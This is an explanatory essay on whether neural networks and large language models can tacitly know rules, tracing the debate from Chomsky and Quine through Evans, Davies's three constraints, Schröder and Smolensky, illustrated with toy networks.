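# Can neural networks have tacit knowledge? The semantic, syntactic and causal constraints

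## What is tacit knowledge of a rule, and what is inside a neural network?

In cognitive science and philosophy of mind, tacit knowledge of a rule is knowledge that shapes what someone does even though they cannot state the rule. The idea took hold in 1960s linguistics, where it described ordinary speakers' knowledge of grammar. Around 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies asked whether an artificial neural network, a system of many simple connected units, could know a rule in this way. He set three conditions and concluded that typical networks do not strictly meet them. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, loosens one of the conditions and concludes that large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, meet them.

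### Chomsky's internalised grammar

An English speaker can tell that "the dog chased the cat" is a sentence and that "dog the chased cat the" is not, and can do the same for sentences that nobody has uttered before. The number of possible sentences is unlimited, so a memorised list cannot account for this ability. The linguist Noam Chomsky went further in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), where he took it as obvious that every speaker has "mastered and internalized" a generative grammar, a system of rules that explicitly assigns a structure to each sentence of a language. Speakers need not be aware of these rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and what they report about their own grammar may be wrong. Chomsky compared this with the study of vision, where the main aim is to explain what a person sees, and what the person says about seeing is secondary.

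Chomsky separated competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of that knowledge. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so it gives only indirect evidence about competence. He also warned that a generative grammar assigns structures to sentences but does not model the steps by which a speaker produces or understands them. He still expected a reasonable model of those steps to contain the grammar as a basic component. But if the grammar does not describe the steps, it is not yet clear what has to be true inside a speaker for her to have one grammar and not another.

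The same facts can also be described without attributing knowledge of rules to anyone. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the example of a cyclist rounding a corner. A complicated set of equations correctly describes her movements, but she doesn't need to know them to stay upright. Perhaps grammar describes speakers in the same way. If so, anyone who claims that speakers tacitly know its rules has to argue for that claim.

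### Quine's challenge

The philosopher W. V. Quine turned this worry into a precise challenge in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two grammars of English, one old-fashioned and modelled on Latin, the other streamlined, that pick out exactly the same infinite set of sentences. Logicians call such grammars extensionally equivalent. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the old grammar, boys at another learn it from the new one, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars fit the behaviour of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it.

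For Quine, a rule fits behavior if it truly describes it, as the law of falling bodies describes falling bodies. A rule guides behavior only if it helps cause it, and Quine added that the person must know the rule and be able to state it. Native speakers of English did not learn from either textbook and cannot state either grammar, so on his account both grammars fit them but neither guides them. Chomsky needed a relation between fitting and guiding that would allow a speaker to have one grammar and not an equivalent one, even though she cannot state the grammar she has.

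Appealing to simplicity does little to show which grammar is the right one. Quine observed that if every rival were hopelessly complicated, linguists could go on choosing the simplest rules that yield the right sentences, and the further claim that speakers have those rules in mind would add nothing. That claim has content only where there are several manageable grammars. Suppose that two grammars allow the same sentences overall, but one divides "dogs chase cats" into "dogs" and "chase cats", and the other into "dogs chase" and "cats". Asking speakers which division is the real one is circular, because the linguist does not yet know what the question means.

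Quine called for a criterion for the intermediate notion rather than declaring it empty, and suggested that speakers' dispositions might supply one, for example a readiness to accept certain transformations of a sentence, or certain inferences, and not others. King, in *Quine and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered these arguments adequately, but disputes it. For the question about networks, the outcome of that exchange matters less than Quine's notion of "guiding", which requires both that the rule correspond to a cause of the behaviour and that the one behaving be able to state the rule. The two conditions can be separated, so a defender of tacit knowledge can keep the causal one and drop the other. Evidence about what goes on inside the speaker then becomes relevant, and two systems that behave alike may still differ in which rules they know.

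### Conformity, explicit storage and tacit knowledge

The English plural illustrates the distinctions. The written "s" sounds like an s in "cats" and like a z in "dogs". Leaving aside irregular nouns and words such as "buses", the ending has the s sound after voiceless consonants like t, p and k, and the z sound after everything else. Most native speakers always follow this pattern, even though they have never heard of it.

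A memoriser, a language student and a child might all pronounce the plurals of familiar nouns the same way. The memoriser has learned the sound of each plural separately. The student checks a card with the rule on it before speaking. In the child's brain, a single mechanism registers whether the noun's last sound is voiced and sets the ending to match. All three conform to the rule, meaning that their behaviour fits it, whatever produces that behaviour.

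The student also has explicit storage: the rule exists as a structured item that has to be looked up before use. The child has no such item, but has one state that helps to produce every transition (a passage from an input state to an output state) from a singular noun to its plural. Tacit knowledge of a rule is a state that is a common cause of all the transitions the rule covers, whether or not the rule is written down. The student's card can be a common cause too. The memoriser has a separate cause for each transition instead of a common one.

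Damage would reveal the difference. A fault in the child's mechanism would disturb the whole class of plurals, whereas the memoriser could lose "cats" and keep "hats". Budding makes the corresponding point about networks, that an intervention (a deliberate change to an internal state or weight to see which outputs change) can distinguish systems whose ordinary behaviour is the same. Budding takes this to be the answer that Davies's account offers to Quine.

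A person can have a rule explicitly stored in their mind without being aware of it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that people tie their shoes by running through instructions that are represented in their minds but that they cannot report. Expert systems, Budding's example of explicit storage, are a plainer case. These programs draw on a database of rules and statements that people have entered. When asked for the capital of France, such a program retrieves the statement that Paris is the capital and answers from it.

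The more famous use of the phrase "tacit knowledge" goes back to Polanyi, who wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes experts using such knowledge when they ignore a fringe physics paper because of what they have absorbed from talking with one another. Tacit knowledge of a rule depends instead on what causes a system's behaviour, and an outside observer may be able to write the rule down in full.

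### Units, weights and training

An artificial neural network contains no database of rules. It consists of units, each of which holds a single number, its activation, and of connections between units, each of which has a number of its own, its weight. To arrive at its activation, a unit multiplies every incoming activation x by the weight w of the connection, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

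a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f leaves positive totals as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For example, a unit might have two inputs, weights of 2 and −3, and b = 0. If the incoming activations are 1 and 0.5, the total is 2 − 1.5, and the unit's activation is 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the total falls to −1 and the unit's activation is 0. In *Distributed Memory and the Representation of General and Specific Information*, McClelland and Rumelhart (1985) built a model of human memory from simple units like these, which excite and inhibit one another through modifiable connections. Theorists who modelled the mind this way became known as connectionists, and Davies had their networks in mind.

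Units are usually arranged in layers, with each layer taking its input from the one before. An activation vector is the list of numbers that gives the state of a set of units at one moment, so a layer turns one vector into another. A vector of a thousand numbers is also a point in a space of a thousand dimensions, so two vectors can be near each other or far apart. Activations change with every input, but the weights stay fixed after training and contain whatever the network has retained from it.

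Nobody sets the weights by hand. They start out more or less random, and a training program adjusts them by example. For a language model the examples are stretches of text, and the task is to predict what comes next. The program scores each prediction with a number, the loss, which is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the continuation actually found in the text. If the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.1 where the text has "Paris", the loss is about 2.3; at 0.9 it is about 0.1. Calculus then yields, for each weight, the direction in which a small change would lower the loss, and the program moves every weight a little that way:

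new w = old w − η × (∂loss/∂w)

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous quantity of text.

In its basic form, the loss measures fit in Quine's sense. It measures whether the network's output is right, but not directly whether one mechanism produces a whole family of right outputs or each has its own. Budding gives the example of a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs. Its behaviour may conform both to the rule that pointy ears mean a cat and floppy ears a dog, and to the rule that slitted pupils mean a cat and round pupils a dog. Testing it on a picture that combines floppy ears with slitted pupils would show which rule its behaviour fits, but not what causes that behaviour. She also cites a real case that Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019, in which an image classifier labelled horses correctly because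 the horse pictures in its training data carried a watermark. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the classifier's good scores had hidden the fault.

Looking at a network's weights does not easily settle such matters. Hinton explains in *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* that the simplest code for a network to use dedicates one unit to each thing. This code is easy to understand but very inefficient when things are made up of components, since it is unclear whether there should be a unit in reserve for every combination, such as "big yellow Volkswagen". The alternative is distributed representation, which Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) defined as representing each item by a pattern of activity over many units, with each unit helping to represent many items. Four units that can be on or off can represent four items if each item has its own unit,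 or sixteen if each has its own pattern. In a distributed representation, no unit belongs to any one item, and changing a single weight may affect many items. Budding argues that, for this reason, one cannot in general match weights to rules one by one, and neural networks lack explicit knowledge of rules.

### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. The easiest way to see how they work is to follow a single prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in".

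The text first has to become numbers. A program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. A real tokeniser might split "Eiffel" into pieces, but suppose each word here is one token, which makes five. The model has a table with one row for every token in its vocabulary. Each row is a vector learned in training, called the token's embedding. The embedding doesn't depend on context, so "Tower" has the same one in this prompt as in a prompt about the Tower of London. The model takes in word order separately, either by adding to the vectors or by adjusting the calculation inside the attention layers.

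There are now five vectors, one at each position in the prompt. They pass through a stack of blocks, each made up of an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Neither layer replaces the vector at a position. Each computes an increment and adds it on. If h stands for the vectors as they enter a block, and one leaves out some rescaling, then

after the attention layer: h′ = h + Attention(h)

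after the MLP layer: h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Its final value at every position is the original embedding plus everything the layers have added.

Attention layers move information between positions. At the last position, "in", the layer multiplies the running vectors by trained matrices of weights to compute a query vector for "in", and a key vector and a value vector for "in" and each position before it. It scores each key against the query by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products, then converts the scores into shares that sum to one. The shares might be 0.6 for "Tower", 0.2 for "Eiffel", 0.1 for "in" and 0.05 each for "The" and "is" (invented figures). The layer averages the value vectors in those proportions, multiplies the result by more trained weights, and adds it to the running vector at "in". The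 shares vary from prompt to prompt, though the matrices stay the same. A layer usually runs several such operations side by side, and in models of this kind a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vector at "Tower" can pick up information from "Eiffel" in the same way, and from then on it can differ from the vector for a tower in London.

The MLP layer processes each position separately, using the same weights for every position and prompt. It is a small network of the older kind. The running vector feeds a wide layer of units, each unit computes its activation by the formula above, and a second set of weights turns those activations into an increment the same length as the running vector. Budding notes recent suggestions that MLP layers enrich the model's internal representations with relevant context, and much of the evidence about where models store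 facts concerns these layers.

After the last block, the model uses the final vector at "in" to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. If training has gone well, "Paris" gets one of the highest probabilities. To write a longer text, a program picks a token, appends it to the prompt and repeats the process.

The model does not look up a sentence saying that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris at any point along this path. Still, Budding counts such a fact as a semantic rule, because it links a class of inputs to one answer. "The Eiffel Tower is in", "To see the Eiffel Tower, I need to go to" and other rewordings should all lead to "Paris". A model that completes them correctly conforms to the rule, even if training has produced a separate route for each wording. Tacit knowledge would require a state or mechanism that helps to produce completions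 of this one kind. The network as a whole is too broad to meet this requirement, because it helps to produce all the model's other outputs too. Trained networks conform to many rules of grammar and fact, but it remains to be asked whether they tacitly know any of them.

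## What do the three constraints require?

The philosopher Gareth Evans answered Quine's challenge in *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981). He argued that which of two equivalent grammars a speaker has depends on what causes her responses, and Davies developed his three constraints from that answer. Evans and Davies both used invented cases with few enough sentences or words for a reader to count.

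### Evans's hundred sentences

Evans's language has ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so the language has 100 sentences. If "a" names John and "F" means "is bald", then "Fa" means that John is bald. A theory of meaning for the language has to give the condition under which each sentence is true. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), an online essay on the debate, compares three theories that do this.

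The simplest theory is a list of 100 axioms, one per sentence. Another theory needs only 20, one per word. Its axiom for "a" is that "a" refers to John. Its axiom for "F" is that joining "F" to a name gives a sentence that is true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald. Together, these two axioms give the meaning of "Fa", and each helps give the meanings of ten sentences. A third theory has 21 axioms. Its axiom for "F" is only that "F" applies to bald things. The extra axiom, which covers joining a predicate to a name, is that a sentence is true if and only if its predicate applies to whatever its name refers to.

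The three theories give the same results for all 100 sentences, so in Quine's terms they all fit any speaker of the language. Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of such a theory is a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A mere tendency to respond correctly is not enough, because someone who has memorised the 100 sentences also tends to respond correctly to every sentence containing "a", through ten separate habits. Evans therefore required a single state of the speaker that figures in the causal explanation of her response to every sentence containing "a", and another such state for each of the other words. The memoriser has 100 states, each of which explains her response to one sentence.

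Learning and forgetting can be evidence for one arrangement or the other. Suppose that a speaker hears a new name in two sentences and at once understands it with the other eight predicates. Or suppose that after an injury she no longer understands any of the ten sentences containing "a", but still understands the other 90. We would expect both events if she has one state for each word, but they would be remarkable coincidences if she has memorised the sentences one by one.

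Evans's proposal does not distinguish the theory with 20 axioms from the theory with 21. The extra axiom is not about any particular word, so both theories ascribe the same 20 dispositions to the speaker. Davies addressed this problem in a 1987 paper subtitled *Can a 5% Difference Matter?* (one axiom is 5% of 20). He required the causal structure inside the speaker to mirror the derivational structure of the theory. If the theory uses the same axiom to derive the meanings of several sentences, a single state in the speaker must help explain her understanding of all of them. On the theory with 21 axioms, one state must therefore help explain her understanding of all 100 sentences.

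A speaker who lost that state would lose the whole language, which reveals little about how her knowledge is divided. Davies considered revision instead. Suppose usage shifts so that "Fa" means that John *was* bald, and every other sentence changes in the same way. A speaker whose states mirror the 21 axioms can alter the state for joining, and this changes the meanings she gives to all 100 sentences. If her states mirror the 20 axioms, she has to alter ten states, one for each predicate.

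### Syst and List

Davies also applied the idea to reading aloud. His example uses 125 three-letter strings, with five possible letters in each position. Each letter has one sound in its position, so 15 letter-sound rules describe how to pronounce all the strings, and each string uses three of them. The rule for initial "b", for instance, applies to 25 strings, because five middle letters and five final letters can follow it.

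Two imaginary readers, Syst and List, both pronounce all 125 strings perfectly. Syst works out each pronunciation from the 15 rules. List has 125 separate entries, each pairing a whole string with its pronunciation, and uses each entry only for its own string. The difference between them shows when something inside them changes.

| | Syst | List |
|---|---|---|
| What does the work | 15 rules | 125 entries |
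| Effect of losing one item | 25 strings each lack one sound; 100 are unaffected | One string is lost entirely; 124 are unaffected |
| Changes needed if initial "b" takes a new sound | 1 | 25 |
| Fewest strings that bring every item into use | 5 | 125 |

Without the rule for initial "b", Syst can still work out the last two sounds of "bat". If List loses the entry for "bat", he can't work out any of its pronunciation, but he reads "bad" and "bag" as before. If Syst also loses the rule for a middle "a", the losses affect 45 strings, the 25 that begin with "b" plus the 25 with "a" in the middle, less the five in both groups. Those five lack two sounds each. To imitate this pattern, List would have to lose only part of each entry, in exactly the right 45 entries.

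A reader might instead store the 25 openings, such as "ba" and "be", and combine them with five rules for final letters, or store the 25 endings, such as "at" and "en", and combine them with five rules for initial letters. Either reader would use 30 items and read all 125 strings correctly. Quine's question about which division is real has an answer for these two readers, because losing the stored item "ba" would affect five strings that begin alike in the first, while losing "at" would affect five that end alike in the second.

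### The three constraints

Davies's constraints apply to any system, person or machine, that passes from input states to output states. They concern what the states represent, what causes the transitions, and which physical properties of the inputs trigger those causes.

*Semantic description* requires that we can describe a system's input and output states by what they represent. In Syst, an input state represents the string "bat" and an output state represents its pronunciation. Without such descriptions, we could still record which physical states follow which, but there would be no rule about letters and sounds for the system to know. As Budding notes, Davies does not say in detail what gives a state its meaning. He also does not require that whatever lies between input and output have such a description. Some part of Syst must make its outputs follow the rule for initial "b", but that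 part need not represent the rule or anything else.

A worry raised by the philosopher Crispin Wright shows why Davies needs the semantic constraint as well as the causal one. According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Wright objected that a match between a theory and a speaker's causal structure might show only that she is sensitive to the form of sentences, not their meaning. Alexander Miller replied that a theory that has to deliver the right meanings for whole sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever terms its axioms use. His reply works only if there are meanings at the output for the theory to get right, and a causal diagram of the speaker does not supply them.

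*Causal systematicity* is the central constraint. Davies calls a process causally systematic relative to a pattern if the system contains "a component mechanism or processor that operates as a causal common factor" in all the transitions that fit the pattern. Syst's reading is causally systematic relative to each of the 15 letter-sound patterns, and List's relative to none of them. The reader who stores whole openings and has rules for final letters is causally systematic relative to only five.

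A system can meet the constraints for one pattern but not for another, so the question has to specify the pattern. Suppose that all five of the possible first letters are consonants. Syst then conforms to the rule that strings starting with a consonant letter start with a consonant sound. But she does not tacitly know this broader rule, because she has five separate mechanisms for first letters and none of them helps with all 125 strings. Budding illustrates the constraints with a toy network that answers "Paris" or "Berlin" to prompts about tourist attractions. This network might have one mechanism for prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another for prompts about the Sacré Coeur. It would then be causally systematic relative to each landmark's location, but not relative to the pattern that maps every landmark in Paris to "Paris".

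*Syntactic structure* requires inputs that are alike in meaning to share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. "Syntactic" does not refer to grammar here. In Syst, a certain group of brain cells might fire whenever a string begins with "b", and this firing would be the shared property. In Budding's example for the toy network, a unit or a pattern of activation at the input layer is active whenever the prompt is about the Eiffel Tower. Whenever it is active, the network uses its mechanism for the Eiffel Tower.

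### Why a common mechanism needs syntax

It may seem odd to place a condition on the inputs at all, given that tacit knowledge is a matter of what happens between input and output. Davies argued that the condition follows from causal systematicity. He took his notion of syntax from Fodor, who set out in *Psychosemantics* (1987) what a property of a mental representation must be like in order to count as syntactic. It must meet three conditions:

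- It is a physical property of the representation, though possibly an abstract one, as shape is.
- It is correlated with what the representation means.
- It determines the representation's causes and effects.

Fodor compared syntax to the shape of a key, which determines what locks the key will open. A locksmith may know a key as "the key to the cellar", but the lock responds only to the key's shape. The arrangement is useful because shapes reliably correspond to doors.

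The argument starts from a system like Syst, in which one mechanism helps to pronounce all the strings that begin with "b". Because the mechanism is physical, it can respond to the fact that an input represents an initial "b" only if that fact makes a physical difference to the input. The mechanism operates for the 25 strings that begin with "b" and not for the other 100, so those 25 input states must share a physical property that the others lack and that activates the mechanism. This property is physical, it is correlated with representing an initial "b", and it has the right effects, so it satisfies Fodor's conditions for a syntactic property. A process that is causally systematic relative to a semantic pattern must therefore have inputs with a matching syntactic property.

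The inference from one mechanism to one shared property is the step most open to doubt. Suppose a lock opens to five keys of quite different shapes. The keys have in common that they open the lock, but this only restates that each of them works. If "being one of the states that set this mechanism going" counted as a physical property, every common mechanism would come with syntax automatically, and the third constraint would be empty. Davies therefore needs a property that one can identify in the inputs apart from the mechanism's response. A common mechanism may not always require such a property. Budding holds that inputs can reach a shared mechanism by being similar, without having any one property in common.

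The argument also implies that if inputs alike in meaning share no syntactic property, the process cannot be causally systematic relative to that meaning, because no mechanism can pick those inputs out. Davies used this reasoning to conclude that networks with distributed representations are not strictly causally systematic.

### Rules in the wiring

Causal systematicity requires only a component that produces the right outputs for the right inputs. Someone who consults a chart of 15 rules meets this requirement by using explicitly stored rules. But a rule can also be wired in as a processor that takes initial "b" as input and gives a b sound as output, with no stored statement of the rule anywhere in the system.

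A very small network can show this. It has 15 input units, one for each letter in each position, and 15 output units, one for each sound in each position. Its units turn negative totals into zero. The input unit for initial "b" is connected to the output unit for an initial b sound with a weight of 1, the other 14 pairs are connected in the same way, and all other weights and constants are zero. When the input is "bat", its three input units have an activation of 1, and so do the three matching output units. The network pronounces all 125 strings as Syst does. Its rule for initial "b" is a single connection, and cutting it removes the first sound from the 25 strings that begin with "b".

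A network can also read like List. It has the same input and output units, with 125 units between them, one for each string. The middle unit for "bat" has a weight of 1 from each of its three letters, 0 from every other letter, and a constant of −2. When the input is "bat", the total is 3 − 2 = 1 and the unit turns on. When the input is "bad", only two letters match, so the total is 2 − 2 = 0 and the unit stays off. Each middle unit turns on the three sounds of its string. This network gives the same outputs as the one with 15 connections, but removing a middle unit eliminates the output for only one string.

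Both networks have an input unit that is active for every string beginning with "b". In the list-like network, however, this shared feature does not activate a shared mechanism. A different middle unit responds to each of the 25 strings, and its response depends on all three letters. The feature is physical and correlates with the meaning, but it does not have the causal role that Fodor's third condition requires. So one has to find out how the system uses a common input feature, as well as whether there is one.

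Not every rule in a system can be one that the system looks up. A reader who had to consult a rule before taking any step would first have to consult a rule for consulting rules, and so on without end. Lewis Carroll argued similarly in 1895 that adding a principle of inference to a list of premises does not by itself get anyone to draw the conclusion. Fodor, the leading defender of explicit mental representation, accepted that the rules of a mental process might be built into the machinery, but held that the representations the process works on are explicit. Davies's account similarly requires syntax in the inputs but does not require the rule to be written out anywhere.

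### Schröder's criticism

Schröder (1998), in *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought*, argued that Davies's criterion has the counterintuitive result of putting distributed networks in the same class as look-up tables. A look-up table such as List fails the criterion because every transition has its own cause. On Davies's view, a distributed network also fails because inputs alike in meaning share no property that would send them all through one mechanism. By this criterion, both systems merely conform to the rules.

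Yet the two systems work very differently. List does not use his entry for "bat" to read "bad", and he has no way to work out how to pronounce a string that is not among his entries. A distributed network uses the same weights for many strings, so training on one string changes how it handles others, and it may correctly pronounce a string it was not trained on. Damage may also make many of the network's outputs slightly worse, whereas List would lose one completely. A test for knowledge of rules seems to miss something if it cannot distinguish these two systems.

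Schröder therefore proposed a modified interpretation of causal systematicity, meant to keep them apart. He linked it to the idea that several dispositions can have the same categorical base. A disposition is a tendency, such as the tendency of a glass to break, and its categorical base is the structure that accounts for it. For example, the mobile electrons in copper explain why it conducts both electricity and heat. Similarly, one set of weights could be the base of a network's dispositions to follow many rules, without a separate part for each rule. List has no such common base, since each of his entries accounts for a single response.

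This gives distributed networks more credit than Davies's version does, but it weakens the claim that any particular rule is at work. If all 15 letter-sound rules have the same base, then citing that base explains the b sound in "bat" no better than the n sound in "pen". Schröder held that an implicit rule might be psychologically real without being causally efficacious, that is, without itself bringing anything about. But Davies's criterion was meant to show how a rule could guide behaviour, so he seems entitled to ask for a cause that belongs to the rule. Schröder's objection does establish that failing the criterion tells us little about how a system works, since a system can fail either because it has 125 unrelated causes or because its causes are so thoroughly shared that none belongs to a single rule.

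Schröder's other complaint was about syntax. Davies hoped to show that thought is causally systematic, that causal systematicity requires syntax, and that thinking therefore requires a language of thought, a system of mental representations built up like sentences. Schröder replied that Davies begs the question in arguing that thought is causally systematic, and that his notion of a syntactic property is too weak to support the conclusion. Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had given a more demanding definition of a language of thought, as representational states with "combinatorial syntactic and semantic structure". For example, the representation of "John loves Mary" has parts that stand for John, for loving and for Mary, and the same parts can recur in the representation of "Mary loves John".

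A property can meet Fodor's three conditions without being a part of anything. Suppose a machine receives each of the 125 strings as a single musical note. The note's pitch stands for the first letter, its loudness for the middle letter, and its duration for the last, with five possible values for each. A circuit that responds to pitch can then handle all 25 strings beginning with "b". Pitch is a physical property, it corresponds to the first letter, and it determines what the circuit does. But pitch is not a part of the note in the way that "b" is a part of the written word "bat", and nobody could move the pitch to where the duration was.

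This objection looks sound, but it weakens only the argument for a language of thought. The case for tacit knowledge of the 15 rules is as strong for the machine with the notes as for one that receives written letters. If anything, the objection helps the case for crediting a neural network with such knowledge, since an activation vector is more like a note than a word. The third constraint requires the vectors to share a property, not to contain symbols as parts.

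### How specific must a common factor be?

A causal common factor must be specific to its pattern as well as common to the transitions within it. List's brain as a whole helps to produce all 125 of his transitions, and so does his blood supply. If that made his brain a causal common factor, he would tacitly know all 15 rules, and so would any system that conformed to them. A neural network taken as a whole can't count as a common factor for the same reason. Davies's definition suggests this requirement by requiring a component mechanism, and Budding applies it in describing the toy network, where one causal process handles the prompts about the Eiffel Tower and another handles those about the Brandenburg Gate.

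In practice, this can be tested by changing the proposed factor, which should affect every transition in the pattern and no others. Cutting the connection for initial "b" in the small Syst-like network passes this test, since it changes the 25 strings that begin with "b" and leaves the other 100 unchanged. Removing a middle unit from the list-like network leaves nearly all strings unchanged, but these include 24 of the 25 that begin with "b". Switching off either network affects all 25, but it also affects every other string.

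A component that produces more than the pattern does not always count against tacit knowledge. The mechanism that gives the English plural its s or z sound might also produce the endings of "walks" and "runs" and of "the cat's" and "the dog's". The speaker would then still have a common factor, but it would belong to a more general rule than the one for plurals. How specific the component is therefore helps to identify which rule she knows. A whole network, by contrast, matches no rule narrower than a complete list of what the network does.

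Counting the transitions that a factor affects is not enough either. In Evans's language, the state that mirrors the axiom about joining helps to produce the understanding of all 100 sentences, but so does the speaker's whole brain. The state differs in what happens when it is altered. Revising it can move every sentence into the past tense while "a" still refers to John and "F" still applies to bald things, whereas altering a brain at random has no such orderly effect.

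A common factor has to mediate between inputs and outputs. The list-like network has an output unit for an initial b sound, and destroying it would spoil the 25 strings that begin with "b" and no others, just as cutting the connection does in the Syst-like network. But this does not show that the list-like network has a rule, because the output unit is where those 25 transitions end. Between the inputs and outputs, the list-like network uses 25 separate units.

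*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* recounts a harder case, which Davies himself described. A speaker of Evans's language has memorised the meanings of all 100 sentences and stores them in a grid of ten by ten memory cells. Each row contains the sentences with a particular name, and each column contains the sentences with a particular predicate. The cells need two kinds of nutrient to keep working, one flowing along the rows and the other down the columns. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker forgets all ten sentences containing "a" and no others. The supply to that row is therefore common to ten transitions that share a semantic pattern, and specific to them. By the test of damage, this speaker knows the axiom for "a", even though by hypothesis she has only a list.

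Davies's diagnosis was that the nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells. It would nourish false entries as readily as true ones. If "a" becomes a name for Harry, no adjustment to the flow of nutrients will correct the entries for the ten sentences, and the speaker has to rewrite ten cells. A speaker who has a state for the word "a" would need to make only one change. The appropriate test of a common factor is therefore whether changing it produces different and fitting outputs, not merely whether removing it makes the outputs disappear.

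According to the essay, this may not settle the matter. If a trick with nutrients can imitate the loss of an axiom, a more elaborate one might imitate its revision, and Davies does not fully explain what makes a causal process sensitive to information. The doubt is fair up to a point, but whenever the bearer of "a" changed, whoever the new bearer was, the more elaborate device would have to alter all ten entries so that each attributed its old predicate to the new person. Such a device would depend on who "a" refers to and would control ten sentences accordingly, so it is hard to see what it would lack that a speaker with a state for the word "a" has.

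## Why did Davies conclude that connectionist networks fail?

Davies's case against networks depends on how they code their inputs. He made it in *Connectionism, Modularity, and Tacit Knowledge* (1989) and returned to the subject in *Knowledge of Rules in Connectionist Networks* (1990). He argued against networks that use distributed representations, drawing on the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's account of them.

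### The dimension shift

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, contrasted two ways of explaining how a system does a task. In a conventional program, the parts have the same subject matter as the task. A program that plays a game, for example, has one part that generates possible moves and another that evaluates them. In the networks that interested Smolensky, each unit codes something finer than the concepts people use to describe the task. One of his examples is a network from 1986 that turns English verbs into their past tenses. People describe this task with words such as "go" and "went", but the network's units code features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness", and a large pattern over many such features represents "go".

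Smolensky, borrowing from the philosopher John Haugeland, called this a shift of dimension. He compared it with how physicists explain heat. Thermodynamics describes a gas by its temperature, but the mechanics that explains the gas's behaviour describes moving molecules, which individually have no temperature.

The shift matters to Davies mainly because Smolensky argued that a concept has no single fixed pattern. His example came from Pylyshyn, who had suggested in a 1984 debate that a network's representation of coffee is what remains after subtracting "cup without coffee" from "cup with coffee". Smolensky did the subtraction with some rough features and was left with several, including brown liquid with curved sides and bottom, brown liquid touching porcelain, hot liquid and a burnt smell. This represents coffee as it is in a cup, since the curved sides and the porcelain come from the cup.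 Starting instead with "can with coffee", "tree with coffee" or "man with coffee" leaves a different pattern each time. Smolensky said that these patterns have a family resemblance.

### From varying patterns to overlapping causes

Davies's third constraint requires all inputs about coffee to share a physical property that determines how the system processes them. In a network, the properties that affect processing are the activations of the input units. If the pattern for coffee varies with context, each context activates different units and so uses a different set of weights, though the sets overlap. There may then be no unit or fixed group of units that is active for every input about coffee and for no other input. In that case, the inputs have no syntactic property that corresponds to coffee. Davies had argued that causal systematicity requires such a property, so he concluded that the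 network's processing is not causally systematic relative to coffee.

For example, a toy network with invented numbers has five input units, one for each feature, and one output unit for the word "coffee". The output unit has a constant of −2 and, as before, turns negative totals into zero.

| Feature | Weight to "coffee" | Coffee in a cup | Coffee in a can | Coffee on a tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
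| Brown | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Burnt smell | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Hot liquid | 1 | yes | no | no |
| Many small pieces | 1 | no | yes | yes |
| Red skin | 2 | no | no | yes |

For each of the three kinds of coffee, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, and the output unit turns on. It stays off for burnt toast (brown, burnt smell), black tea (brown, hot liquid) and an apple (red skin), since each gives 2 − 2 = 0. For all six inputs, the network conforms to the rule that coffee gets the answer "coffee".

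But no connection is common to all three correct answers. If we cut the connection from "brown", the network misses the coffee in the cup and in the can but still recognises the coffee on the tree. If we cut the connection from "many small pieces", it misses the can and the tree but still recognises the cup. All three answers share the output unit, but only as the endpoint of the transitions. The three inputs also all have a total above 2, but this only restates that the output unit responds to them. In a larger network with hidden units between input and output, the same weights would also help with toast and tea, so damage to them would affect more than coffee.

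### What "approximately correct" means

Davies concluded that attributions of tacit knowledge to connectionist networks are at best approximately correct. His argument assumes that the networks have meaningful states, because we must be able to say that several patterns all represent coffee before we can ask whether they have anything else in common.

Davies's conclusion also depends on which rule is in question. In the toy network, the connection from "brown" contributes whenever the input is brown, regardless of its other features. A network may therefore have a single cause for a pattern stated in terms of finer features such as "brown", but not for one stated in terms of coffee.

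The more the patterns overlap, the better the approximation must be. If nine-tenths of the features active for coffee were the same in every context, damage to those features would disturb nearly all the network's responses to coffee, and it would be only slightly wrong to say that the network knows a rule about coffee. If the patterns shared only a tenth of their features, the rule would describe the network's behaviour but explain little about its causes. Davies's conclusion that connectionist networks fail applies to both cases.

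Smolensky mostly agreed with Davies about the networks, but he did not regard approximation as a defect. He held that what the coffee patterns have in common directly causes the network to process them in similar ways, so their "approximate equivalence" plays nearly the same role as the exact sameness of the word "coffee" in different sentences. He also thought that human intuition works this way. In his view, describing the mind in terms of symbols and rules is roughly like using classical mechanics in place of quantum mechanics. The description is a good approximation in some situations, and the deeper theory should explain which ones.

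Davies made an exception for rules that people follow consciously. A beginner who has memorised a rule retrieves it each time she needs it. As she practises, her network develops weights that lead straight from input to output, until she gives the answer before she can retrieve the rule. By Davies's standard, the beginner comes closer than the expert to having one cause for all the cases, which is odd if the expert is supposed to know the rule better.

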